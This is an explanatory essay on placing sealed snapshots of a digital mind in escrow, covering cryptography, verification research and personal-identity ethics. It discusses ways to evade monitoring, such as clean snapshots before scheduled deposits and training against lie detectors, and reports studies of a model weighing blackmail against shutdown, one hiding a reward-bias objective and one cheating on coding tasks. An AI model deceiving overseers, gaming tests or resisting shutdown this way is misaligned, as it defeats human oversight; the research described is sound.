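# Sealed copies of a mind, opened only in a dispute: escrowed mental snapshots and the lessons of key escrow

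## What it means to put a copy of a mind in escrow

Escrow is an arrangement in which one party gives something to a third person, who keeps it and passes it on only when an agreed condition is met. People use it mostly for money and property deeds. The word entered cryptography in 1993, when the US government proposed that official agents hold copies of the keys to encrypted telephones, a scheme called the Clipper chip. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the resulting standard in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The notice takes its definition of escrow from Webster's dictionary, which says the third person gives the thing to the grantee "only upon the fulfillment of a condition".

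A mind that exists as a computer file could put a copy of itself in escrow to back a promise. Suppose Mara is such a mind, and Ben wants her help with his business plans but fears she will pass them to a rival. Mara promises not to do so for five years. Ben cannot look inside her mind, and if the plans leak, he may never find out who leaked them. So Mara deposits a sealed snapshot with a custodian when she signs the agreement and every quarter for the five years. Each snapshot is a complete copy of her state at one moment, which someone could examine or run. The snapshots stay sealed unless Ben accuses her of breaking the promise and an arbiter they both accepted at the start allows the opening.

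A custodian's duties to Mara and Ben are fairly settled, at least for ordinary goods. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee report on encryption policy, describes an escrow agent as having no stake in the deal, being legally bound to follow the parties' rules, and being liable for mistakes as well as wrongdoing. Both sides can see the rules. Government key escrow dropped some of these protections, since the telephone's owner could not change the rules and would not know at the time that the agents had released her key. Mara and Ben write their own rules, so their arrangement is closer to the older commercial kind.

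### Keys and fingerprints

Sealing a file means encrypting it. An encryption program scrambles the file using a key, which is a long random number, and the same key unscrambles it. If the cipher is sound, someone without the key can do little better than try every possible key, and each extra bit, or binary digit, doubles the number of keys to try. Going from the 56-bit keys of the old federal standard to Clipper's 80-bit keys made the search about 17 million times longer. Common ciphers now use 128-bit or 256-bit keys.

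Mara's snapshot might run to terabytes, while a 256-bit key fits on a card as 64 characters. One firm can therefore store the encrypted file, which it cannot read without the key, while other people hold the key and can divide it among themselves. Under the 1994 standard, two escrow agents each held one component, and forming the key required both. Secret sharing extends the idea to *n* holders, any *t* of whom can rebuild the key, while fewer than *t* learn nothing about it.

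Mara should also use a new key for each snapshot. One public comment to NIST was that a single released key would open everything its device had ever encrypted or would ever encrypt. With twenty-one keys, a dispute about the spring of the third year exposes only that spring's copy.

The other tool is the hash, or fingerprint. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits, and always gives the same string for the same file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. With a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a fingerprint. So if Mara gives Ben the fingerprint of each snapshot on the day of the deposit, anyone can recompute it once the file is open, and a mismatch shows that somebody changed or swapped the file. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment.

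A fingerprint only hides contents that are hard to guess. If the file held nothing but the word "yes" or "no", Ben could hash both words and see which one matched, so people usually add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A fingerprint also doesn't show where a file came from, so it can't reveal whether a copy of Mara was doctored before it was hashed.

### From promise to deletion

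Nobody seems to have published a protocol for the whole arrangement, so the following sequence is inferred from ordinary escrow and key escrow.

1. Mara and Ben write down the promise, how long it lasts, who will act as custodian and arbiter, and the release condition, meaning the event that permits opening. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with each other across company boundaries, has similar advice for high-value agreements: name the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and the cancellation periods beforehand.
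2. At the agreed moment Mara's host takes the snapshot. Somebody other than Mara probably has to watch this, for the reason just given about doctored copies.
3. Mara encrypts the snapshot and gives Ben two fingerprints, one of the plain file and one of the encrypted file. With the second he can check at any time that the custodian still holds the right thing, without anyone breaking the seal.
4. The custodian receives the encrypted file, and the key holders receive their shares of the key. Steps 2 to 4 repeat every quarter.
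5. In the third year, say, the rival brings out something that looks very like Ben's plans. Ben takes his complaint to the arbiter.
6. The arbiter rules on whether the release condition has come about. If it has not, nothing opens.
7. If it has, the key holders release the keys for the snapshots that bear on the complaint. The arbiter checks the fingerprints, reads the copy or runs it within limits that the contract sets, and answers the question in dispute.
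8. When the dispute is over, or when five years have passed without one, the custodian returns the snapshots or deletes them.

Escrowing a snapshot differs from escrow in a house sale in two ways. First, the grantee in a house sale ends up with the goods, but Ben should not end up with Mara's snapshot, because it holds everything else she knows and thinks, including whatever she has promised to other people. The arbiter is therefore the grantee, and Ben gets only a finding. Ben also has reason to want a good seal, because the snapshot contains his plans too. Second, a custodian who hands back a deed no longer has it, but one who hands back a file may have kept a copy, and Mara has no way to check.

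### Why files and not brains

Copying a file is easy and exact, and it leaves the original running. AI companies already do the storage part of escrow. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. None of this is escrow by the dictionary definition, because the company that made the model also keeps it, with no third party and no release condition.

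Weights alone would not make a complete snapshot either. The essay *Model weight preservation* distinguishes the weights, which encode a model's psychology, from anything the model picks up during a conversation, which sits in temporary activations or in memory outside the weights. If a present-day AI agent made Ben a promise in conversation and the custodian stored only the weights, the arbiter would open a copy with no memory of Ben or the promise. A usable snapshot needs the weights, the running context and any stored notes.

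The difficulty is much worse for human beings. Mapping a brain's wiring at the level of single synapses means chemically fixing the tissue, slicing it and imaging the slices, which researchers can do only after death (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). A human depositor could therefore make only one deposit, rather than one every quarter. Recording from a living brain doesn't fill the gap, because no method yet captures every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

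Even a complete wiring map would leave gaps in a copy of a mind. The best complete map for an animal with moderately complex behaviour is that of the adult fruit fly, finished in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Such a map shows which neuron touches which and how often, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how the contact changes with learning (Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, 2026). If a resolve to keep or break a promise has a physical location, those missing details are a likely place for it. The startup Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and its virtual insect walks, grooms and feeds. After a later set of fly-brain demonstrations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

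Copying a mouse or human brain is further off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging one mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and produce some 500 petabytes of data. Newer methods may reduce the work of mapping the whole mouse brain to about five years and $100 million, and the essay optimistically forecasts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. A diary would not be an adequate substitute for a copy of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can copy the author's style but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, will most likely make one up.

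### Devices that look similar

Mara could publish the fingerprint of her snapshot and keep the file herself, without a custodian. This is a bare hash commitment. It prevents her from later passing off an altered file as the original, but it reveals nothing about the contents, and Ben cannot make her produce the file. If she deletes it, he has only the 64-character fingerprint. Escrow keeps a copy available even if she objects.

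A hostage works because the giver doesn't want to lose it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers using escrow in roughly this way to make a promise by the United States to show restraint in AI believable. The country would hand money, assets or perhaps computing power to a third party and get them back only if it kept its commitments, so it would lose more by breaking them if the deposit were larger. One difficulty is that a country with powerful enough AI might steal the deposit back. Mara's snapshot would make a poor hostage, since she would lose very little if it were deleted while she was still running. It is useful as evidence, which can clear her as well as convict her. She does stand to lose privacy, and perhaps more if the holder decides to run the copy.

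Continuous monitoring would protect Ben better, because someone watching Mara's thoughts all day would catch the leak as it happened, or just before. But she would have no private thoughts for five years, whereas nobody normally reads an escrowed snapshot.

Everybody would prefer a proof that Mara has kept her word without opening the copy. Cryptography does offer proofs of this general type. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent that certifies "sufficient funds" without disclosing its balance. But a balance is a number in a known place, and "sufficient" means that it is larger than another number. Nobody can yet write down the calculation that takes the complete state of a mind and returns whether it means to betray Ben, so there is nothing yet for such a proof to certify. If that calculation existed, the case for escrow would be much weaker, because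 Mara could run the test on herself every morning and send Ben the result.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity system for China in which the state holds in escrow the link between an AI agent and the person behind it, and releases the link only through due process. An investigator who opened that record would learn who was responsible, but not what the agent knew or intended.

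As of October 2026, no full published treatment has turned up of this exact arrangement, in which a sealed copy of the promiser's own mind opens only in a dispute. The nearest writing covers only parts of it. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Paul Christiano (2021) asks how a digital person could stop others from copying and rerunning her. He acknowledges the limits of such protection and describes an attacker who tries a billion different inputs on a snapshot until one gets the desired response. Any arbiter's examination would face the same problem. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Cleo Nardo (2025) discusses deals in which people pay AIs later for having been safe and useful over a fixed term, after checking that they complied. A sealed snapshot could be one way to check, though the proposal doesn't include one.

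### The sealed notes of the French Academy

Sealed deposits of ideas, unlike those of minds, are old. The French Academy of Sciences accepts *plis cachetés*, sealed packets meant to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it. Under its *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the secretariat writes a date and a serial number on the packet, in a special register and on the author's receipt. An author can take the packet back unopened, or after two years ask a commission to open it. Heirs can ask to have it opened but not returned. After a hundred years the Academy may open it on its own initiative.

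Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, writing in Pour la Science (2013), count more than 18,000 sealed packets between 1735 and 2012, with a few before that. One of the earliest had a release condition. On February 1, 1701, Johann Bernoulli sent in his solutions to a mathematical problem set by his brother Jakob, with the instruction that the packet stay shut until Jakob's own solutions had appeared. Very few authors ever asked for their packets to be opened, as though the packets mattered only if a rival turned up. René Blondlot, the physicist who in 1903 announced "N-rays" that turned out not to exist, deposited packets ahead of four of his papers. No one disputed his priority, and he never asked for the packets back or had them opened.

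The best-known packet, number 11,668, came from Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician born in Berlin who had fled the Nazis with his family in 1933 and become French. Bernard Bru and Marc Yor told its story in the newsletter of the Académie des sciences (2001). In the winter of 1939–40 Doeblin was an army telephone operator, and he spent at most an hour a day studying how a particle moves under the combined action of chance and a steady drift. He wrote the results in a school notebook, and the Academy accepted the packet on February 26, 1940. On June 21, surrounded by German lines and with his regiment close to surrender, he destroyed his papers and shot himself.

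The commission opened the packet on May 18, 2000, at the request of Doeblin's brother Claude. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Kahane recalled being moved to find a plain notebook full of crossings-out. It contained a theorem that other mathematicians had rediscovered about twenty years after Doeblin wrote it down, and the register established the date.

Doeblin's notebook survived because he no longer had it when he destroyed his other papers, and a snapshot held by a custodian would also survive if Mara wiped her own memory. But the Academy's packets belong to their authors, who can have them back unopened on request, and a rival with a grievance can't get one opened. If Mara deposited her snapshot on those terms, it would be useless to Ben.

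## What a sealed copy can prove

In the third year the rival releases its product, Ben complains, and the arbiter allows the opening. Ben says Mara broke her promise, which could mean that she never intended to keep it, that she meant to and later changed her mind, or simply that she gave the plans away. A snapshot is good evidence of what she intended, patchier evidence of what she later decided, and often poor evidence of what she did.

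### Intention, decision, act

Only the copy from signing day bears directly on whether Mara made the promise in good faith. If it contains a worked-out scheme to sell the plans, she deceived Ben. If it contains a sincere resolve to keep quiet, that clears her only of deceiving him, because people often break promises they made sincerely. She might also have resolved to keep quiet unless somebody offered her a fortune, or signed without giving it much thought. The arbiter could then know exactly what was in her mind and still have to decide whether it counts as intending to keep a promise, so the contract should define that.

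The quarterly copies can show when Mara changed her mind. If she is still resolved in the April copy and has decided to sell in the July copy, she changed her mind in between. The arbiter doesn't have to open every copy to find the right quarter. By the middle of the third year there are eleven copies, and after opening the oldest and the newest, the arbiter can open the middle one and keep halving the gap, which takes at most four more openings. This only works if she changed her mind once. If she decided to sell in May and thought better of it in June, the April and July copies could both show her resolved, with no sign of the change unless she remembered wavering.

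Memory matters even more when the question is what she did, because a snapshot records an act only through the traces it left in her. A clear memory of sending the plans to the rival, with a date and an address, would be strong evidence, and the arbiter could check it against other records. The absence of such a memory would be much weaker evidence of innocence. Mara might have deleted it. If she is like today's AI agents, it might have been lost when a conversation ended because nobody saved the notes. She might also have given the plans away without noticing, for example by leaving them in a folder that the rival could read.

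Paul Christiano points out in *Secure homes for digital people* that a digital person may have told the outside world something she no longer remembers, because somebody has reset her to an earlier state. A thief with an old copy of Mara could wake it, coax the plans out of it and switch it off. The Mara who signed the agreement would have done nothing wrong, and all her sealed copies would show that, but the rival would still have Ben's plans.

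Ordinary evidence is better at showing what someone did than what they knew. A server log can show that Mara's account sent a file at 3:14 a.m., but not whether she knew what was in it. A snapshot can help answer that second question, so it is most useful to an arbiter who already has the log.

### Whether the file is really Mara

Ben's fingerprints show that the arbiter opens the same file Mara deposited, but not that the file was an accurate copy of her at the time. She could have deposited a copy made before she thought of selling, a copy with the scheme removed, or a copy missing one of her notebooks.

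The obvious remedy is for something other than Mara to take the fingerprint before she can touch the file. The most developed design for this comes from a proposal to police the training of AI models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that a company had not trained a forbidden model, without making the company reveal its legitimate ones. Under the proposal, the firmware of each AI chip (the low-level software built into it) interrupts the chip at random moments, copies whatever part of the network is in its memory, and stores a fingerprint of the copy where only the firmware can write. The company keeps the copies. Later an inspector picks some of the chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks for the matching files. The company can't substitute another file because it wouldn't match.

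Snapshots have to be taken at random moments because a company that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each one. Mara's quarterly deposits have this weakness. She could write her scheme in a notebook on March 31, delete it from her mind, make a clean deposit on April 1 and read the notebook on April 2.

Random snapshots are better at catching long-laid plans than impulses. If they come at an average rate of *f* per day, the chance that at least one falls within a stretch of *T* days is 1 − e^(−*fT*). In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, Mara would have a 95% chance of being caught with a scheme she had in her head for a month, but only about a 5% chance if she thought of it in the morning and sold the plans by evening.

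The chip should also encrypt the snapshot. Otherwise Mara could show Ben the correct fingerprint of her real state and then give the custodian an encrypted file of junk, and nobody would notice until the opening. If the chip also signs the fingerprints of both the plain and the encrypted file, a later mismatch is easier to trace. An encrypted file that no longer matches its fingerprint points to the custodian. If the encrypted file matches but the decrypted one doesn't, the fault is on Mara's side. Shavit says that a company's refusal to cooperate with the checks would itself point to guilt, as it does in a financial audit. That seems fair for Mara too, although a faulty chip could produce the same mismatch, and she should have a chance to show that it did.

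A determined owner could get around all of this. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to look for the damage afterwards. A chipmaker working with the owner could also build a way around the logging into the firmware. And no chip can log what happens on a different machine, so the proposal includes a registry that tracks every advanced chip from the factory to its owner. Ben would have to worry that a second Mara was dealing with the rival on an unregistered machine while the registered one did nothing wrong.

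Christiano describes a device that would help with this, though he designed it to protect the digital person. A small tamper-resistant piece of hardware signs every input she receives along with a number that goes up by one each time, and her code rejects any input without the next number. Nobody can then rewind her or run her twice without her permission. If each of Mara's snapshots recorded the latest number, the arbiter could also see how old the copy was and how many inputs she had received since. But a copy made before the device was installed could still run freely, and the full scheme, which hides her code from whoever runs it, would take a great deal of computation with current cryptography.

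### Replaying her past

A genuine fingerprint doesn't show whether Mara edited herself between two deposits. To check that, the arbiter could replay part of her life. Shavit borrows this idea from research on "proof of learning", where whoever trained a model proves it by keeping a record of the data, the settings and a series of saved checkpoints. The checker picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one in each pair, and sees whether the result is close to the later one. The checker has to allow a margin because hardware noise makes even identical runs drift apart.

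With Mara, the arbiter would start from the April copy, feed it everything she saw and heard up to the next snapshot, and compare the result with that snapshot. If she had cut out a memory by hand, the replayed copy would still have it. It would also lack any legitimate changes she had made, so she should declare those as she makes them. A simpler test would be to give the copy only Ben's letters and check whether it writes the replies he got. This would expose an impostor, but probably not a single missing memory.

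Replaying takes as much computation as the original period did, and it may wrong the copy that has to live through it, which is a question for the next section. It also needs a record of everything Mara perceived, which might be more intrusive than the snapshot. Replaying only a sample of days takes less computation but can easily miss a single edit. If she edited herself on one day of a ninety-day quarter and the arbiter replays nine days, the chance of including that day is one in ten.

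A record could also be forged. Shavit reports that researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks, and that the company in this proposal is a harder opponent, since it knows the true history and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than it used on the training. Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work. But the company has to commit to a record before it knows how anyone will test it. Shavit compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Mara would be in the same position as the company, because she seals her snapshot years before the arbiter chooses the tests.

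Another approach is to look for the edit itself. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made three small modifications to each of two language models. One made the model promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, another made it argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and the third made it promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers took the model's internal activity, subtracted what a reference built from other models could account for, and searched the remainder for patterns. Some patterns were 5 to 22 times as active on text where the planted cause appeared as on ordinary text. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the planted behaviour disappeared.

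An arbiter comparing the April Mara with the July Mara would have a better reference than that, because the April copy is the same mind three months earlier. But the researchers knew what they had planted and which prompts would bring it out, while the arbiter might have to guess. Mara would also have changed in many ordinary ways in those three months.

### Questioning the copy

Once the arbiter has a genuine copy, they can learn from it by running it and asking it questions, or by examining its internal state.

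Running it seems the natural choice. The arbiter wakes the Mara of last April and asks whether she means to keep her promise to Ben. She has most of the original's motives to lie, and she can probably guess why she is talking to an arbiter. But unlike a court questioning a human witness, the arbiter can reset her after an unhelpful answer and ask in a different way, and she will not remember the earlier attempt. This is the billion-input attack that Christiano describes. He adds that even a very wary person is vulnerable, because the attacker only has to find one situation in which she lets her guard down and can then escalate.

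A confession obtained in this way is worthless as evidence, because an examiner who asks enough questions can get one whether Mara is guilty or innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guilty Mara would say something that sounds like a confession in reply to one question in a thousand. An innocent Mara would do so in reply to one in a million, because she misunderstood, was joking or wanted the questions to stop. If the chance per question is *p*, the chance of getting at least one confession from *n* questions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a billion questions, that is practically 1 in both cases.

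If the examiner had asked one question, chosen in advance, a confession would have been a thousand times more likely from a guilty Mara than from an innocent one. The billion questions would still provide useful evidence if the examiner reported every answer, since the innocent copy would confess about a thousand times and the guilty one about a million times. Reporting one confession and discarding the other answers ruins that evidence. The contract should therefore fix the questions and the number of runs beforehand, and require a record of every run. A signed counter like Christiano's could prevent the examiner from misreporting the number. Mara's side should also be able to ask the same questions of a copy that everyone accepts as innocent, perhaps the one from signing day, to see how often it falsely confesses.

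The arbiter could also show the April copy the rival's May offer, run the scene a hundred times and count how often she sells. From a high count, the arbiter could learn a good deal about Mara's character in April. It would not show that the real Mara sold, since she faced the offer once, a month later and perhaps in a different mood.

She may also behave better if she realises that the scene is a test. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this effect in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They placed the model in an invented office, where it learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. They ran six versions of the scene thirty times each. The model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that this was a test. When the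 researchers removed from its internal activity the directions associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

In most of the altered runs it still declined, reasoning that blackmail is wrong, so its suspicion of being tested explained only part of its good behaviour. If an arbiter stages a scene for Mara's copy, the copy may also suspect a test. But removing that suspicion creates another problem, because a copy with some of its thoughts cut out is no longer the copy she deposited, and she could fairly object that its choices are not hers.

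### Reading the copy

In principle, examining a copy's internal state avoids the trouble with asking it questions. For a current language model, this usually still takes some computation. The snapshot holds the weights and the text the model has read, so the examiner runs that text through the weights again, without adding a new question, and inspects the numbers the model computes at each step.

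Gurnee and colleagues do this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The researchers measured how slightly changing those numbers at a given layer affects the model's output, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is one matrix for each layer, the average of the derivative ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(layer), where *h* is the list of numbers. Multiplying the model's current state by that matrix, and then by the one the model uses to choose words, produces a ranked list of words that the state inclines the model to output. In the blackmail scene, before the model had written anything, the list included "leverage" and "blackmail" while it was processing the affair emails, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

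They also tried the lens on models with known faults. Colleagues had trained one model to cater to certain biases of the systems that score its answers and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 even at the start of replies to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a version without the hidden objective. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On forty ordinary coding requests, its lists contained words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply, while a clean model's had essentially none. These results are encouraging for Ben because they suggest that a standing scheme can leave traces even when the mind is busy with something else.

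They are less encouraging for Mara, because the lens gives a list of words without any grammar. "Rival", "plans" and "money" could come from a mind that is plotting to sell or from one that is worried about a burglar. Just before it started to write, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "leverage" and "murder" on its list, yet it never tried to blackmail anyone in 180 unaltered runs. When the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out a sentence, the forbidden thing still reached the top five in nearly every trial. Mara might therefore look guilty even if she was trying hard not to mention Ben's plans to his rival.

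An innocent-looking list doesn't clear her either. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, the part of the model's activity that the lens reads holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the whole. Gurnee and colleagues say that a well-practised misbehaviour might run outside it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the method favours, roughly, directions in which a small disturbance grows and keeps its shape as it passes through the network, so it would more easily miss a thought in some other form.

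Other tools produce whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes an internal state in words and one that tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description was faithful. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did something close to what Ben wants. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, they found that such describers could recover words that other researchers' training methods had taught a model to conceal, even though nobody had trained the describers on the altered model.

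But as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, the reconstruction test only checks that the description contains enough to rebuild the state. It doesn't penalise false additions. If "she will sell the plans in May" and "she will sell the plans in June" lead to equally good reconstructions, training doesn't favour the true one, and the month might decide a case. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing report changes to the method that reduce the number of false claims. They also found that prolonged training can make the tools worse at some auditing tasks.

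The arbiter could also combine the two approaches by asking the copy a question and using its internal state to judge whether the answer is a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors for the UK's AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This makes detectors hard to test, because a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it. So they trained 13 models to hide something and checked in the models' written reasoning that they believed what they were denying. One model, for instance, reasoned that the user was female, chose French word endings accordingly, and then told the user that it had no information about their gender.

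When the researchers had only instructed models to lie, the detectors did well, and did better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, the median accuracy of the three detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected liars whose reasoning showed they were lying. The researchers concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

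Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported a much better result in *Telling FIBS*. They trained their detectors on 163,016 transcripts, mostly of statements that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. They then tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. They removed the written reasoning so that nobody could tell the transcripts apart by their form. Given one lying and one honest transcript, the detector would rank the lie as more suspicious 99.5% of the time. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The researchers say their detectors work in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found that detectors failed.

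An arbiter could easily make too much of those figures. Suppose that fifty people had access to Ben's plans, one of them leaked the plans, and nothing else points to Mara. If the detector flags her denial, the chance that she is the culprit rises from 2% to about 39%, because false alarms among the 49 innocent people would outnumber the one true alarm. If other evidence had already put her chance at one half, the same flag would raise it to about 97%. A detector this accurate could therefore settle a case that was already fairly strong, but its flag would not be enough evidence by itself.

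The figures also come from models that had goals planted by researchers and no chance to practise against the detector. Mara might have both the chance and the motive to practise. Cooney and colleagues call training a model directly against the detectors an important next test. She could take a published detector, adjust herself until it no longer reacted to her lies, and only then make her deposit. But she can't do this with detectors that don't exist yet. If she seals a snapshot in 2026 and the arbiter opens it in 2031, it has to withstand any methods invented in the meantime, and she can't change it.

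## Whether opening a copy wrongs anyone

An arbiter who wakes Mara's snapshot for evidence may be waking a person. The argument that this wrongs the copy has three premises. First, a running copy of Mara would be a subject with experiences of its own, as Mara is. Second, it would wake in an examination room as a witness or suspect in a dispute it might never have heard of. Third, Mara agreed to this, and her agreement may not bind anyone else. If all three premises are true, opening the copy under Ben and Mara's contract wrongs a third person. Philosophers have argued about copied people for decades, but apparently not about copies in escrow, so applying their arguments to Mara is inference.

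### Whether anyone is there

If Mara has no experiences and no interests, neither does her copy, and opening it wrongs neither of them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that an accurate enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that nobody can be sure whether present AI systems are conscious. They also suggest that two beings with the same functioning and the same experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. Ben may believe that Mara is only a clever program, but whatever moral status he gives her, he should also give the copy, even though it came out of a vault.

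The copy might still be just more of Mara, in which case there is nobody new to wrong. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tests this idea with an imaginary machine. A scanner on Earth records every cell of his body, and a replicator on Mars builds an exact duplicate. The old scanner destroyed the original, and some people would call that a fast way to travel. The new one leaves him alive, but with a damaged heart and a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit concludes that the replica is a different person, since "when I pinch myself, he feels nothing". Mara is in the same position, since she might be on holiday while the arbiter questions her copy and would feel none of it.

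*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic and extends the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds it may not fit. The objection has merit, because assigning rights per individual works badly when anyone can create more individuals. A digital mind might think of her separate runs the way a human thinks of separate afternoons, but a miserable run would still be miserable for whoever was experiencing it.

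A stored copy is different because a file on a disk isn't thinking or feeling anything. Parfit mentions a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. Whether or not we say the watch existed during that month, the owner gets it back. A sleeper has interests during a dreamless night because she is going to wake up. Most of Mara's snapshots will never wake, since the custodian deletes them unopened after five years. It is hard to see how keeping one wrongs the copy, though it could easily wrong Mara. Anyone who does wake a copy owes it decent treatment.

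Once a copy runs, the amount of running matters. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, and that a faster computer doesn't reduce the total, because the mind lives through the same things in less time. A billion questions at one minute of experience each would add up to about 1,900 years of questioning, even if the computer finished in a few hours. The arbiter's runs would differ in their questions or answers, so this total would stand even if exact repeats of an experience added nothing. The fairest tests also need the most running, because an innocent copy has to be asked the same questions to show how often she falsely confesses.

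### What the copy wakes up to

A copy's responsibility depends on when she was made. The copy from signing day has done nothing. She was made before the rival's product, the leak and the accusation, and the arbiter wants her only as a witness to what she meant when she signed. If Mara sold the plans in May, the April copy is innocent of the sale too, even if she was already planning it. The July copy remembers selling them, and she did it as much as Mara did, because the sale is in both their pasts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share responsibilities, much as we hold people to account for what they did years ago. That shouldn't extend to a copy made before the sale, who shares Mara's character but didn't sell the plans.

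Even the July copy's interests differ from Mara's, so Mara's lawyer can't properly represent them both. The copy expects to be deleted whatever she says, while Mara loses money and reputation if she is found guilty. The copy might protect Mara out of loyalty, or she might offer a confession in return for staying switched on, and the arbiter should distrust a confession obtained that way.

### Whether Mara's signature binds her copy

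Ben's obvious reply is that the copy remembers signing. She read the clause about opening, thought it over and agreed. The philosopher David Lewis's account of dividing people helps Ben here. As Parfit reports it, Lewis held that there are two people all along, who share every stage of their lives up to the division and none after it. On that view, the original and the copy both signed, so nobody signed on the copy's behalf.

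Parfit's own theory gives the copy little help either. He holds that what matters in survival is Relation R, the psychological links between earlier and later stages of a person, such as memories, intentions and character. These links come in degrees, and *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that weak links can make past commitments less binding. But no time has passed for the copy since the deposit. The copy from signing day is closer to the Mara who signed than the present Mara is, so if either of them has changed too much for the signature to count, it is the present Mara. Later copies have changed somewhat since the signing, but Mara could address this by renewing her consent just before each quarterly snapshot.

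Anyone who excuses the copy because she is a different self also has a problem with the contract itself. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) shows this with one of Parfit's stories. A young Russian socialist who will one day inherit vast estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks her to. By middle age he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she is right to refuse, because she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists and only he could release her.

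Beck replies that if the two selves are that separate, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has aged twenty years as well, so the promise may no longer bind her. By the same reasoning, she may not be his wife, since a marriage vow lapses when a spouse dies. Beck concludes that in such a world nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. Mara's promise to Ben lasts five years, so if she can't commit her later selves, the escrow has nothing to enforce.

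The copy has a better objection based on fairness, and it holds even if she is Mara. People accept burdens for the sake of benefits, and normally the same person gets both. Here the Mara who goes on living gets Ben's fee, while the copy undergoes the examination. Consent also isn't usually final, so a volunteer in a drug trial can leave halfway through even though she remembers signing the form.

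Questioning the copy also raises a legal problem. If the copy is Mara, her signature counts, but so do her legal protections, and many legal systems allow an accused person to stay silent. If the copy is someone else, the arbiter can require her to answer as an ordinary witness, but she never signed the contract. The arbiter can't consistently treat her as Mara to rely on the signature and as someone else to make her answer. Mara could waive her right to silence in the contract, but that leaves open whether the copy could revoke the waiver.

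When the copy wakes, the arbiter should probably tell her the date, what the dispute is about and what will happen to her afterwards, then ask whether she agrees to go on. She probably will, since she will remember agreeing only minutes earlier. The contract can specify the consequences for Mara if the copy refuses. But the arbiter should ask only once and accept the answer. An examiner who resets the copy after every "no" will eventually get a "yes", and that answer will be no more reliable than a confession obtained the same way.

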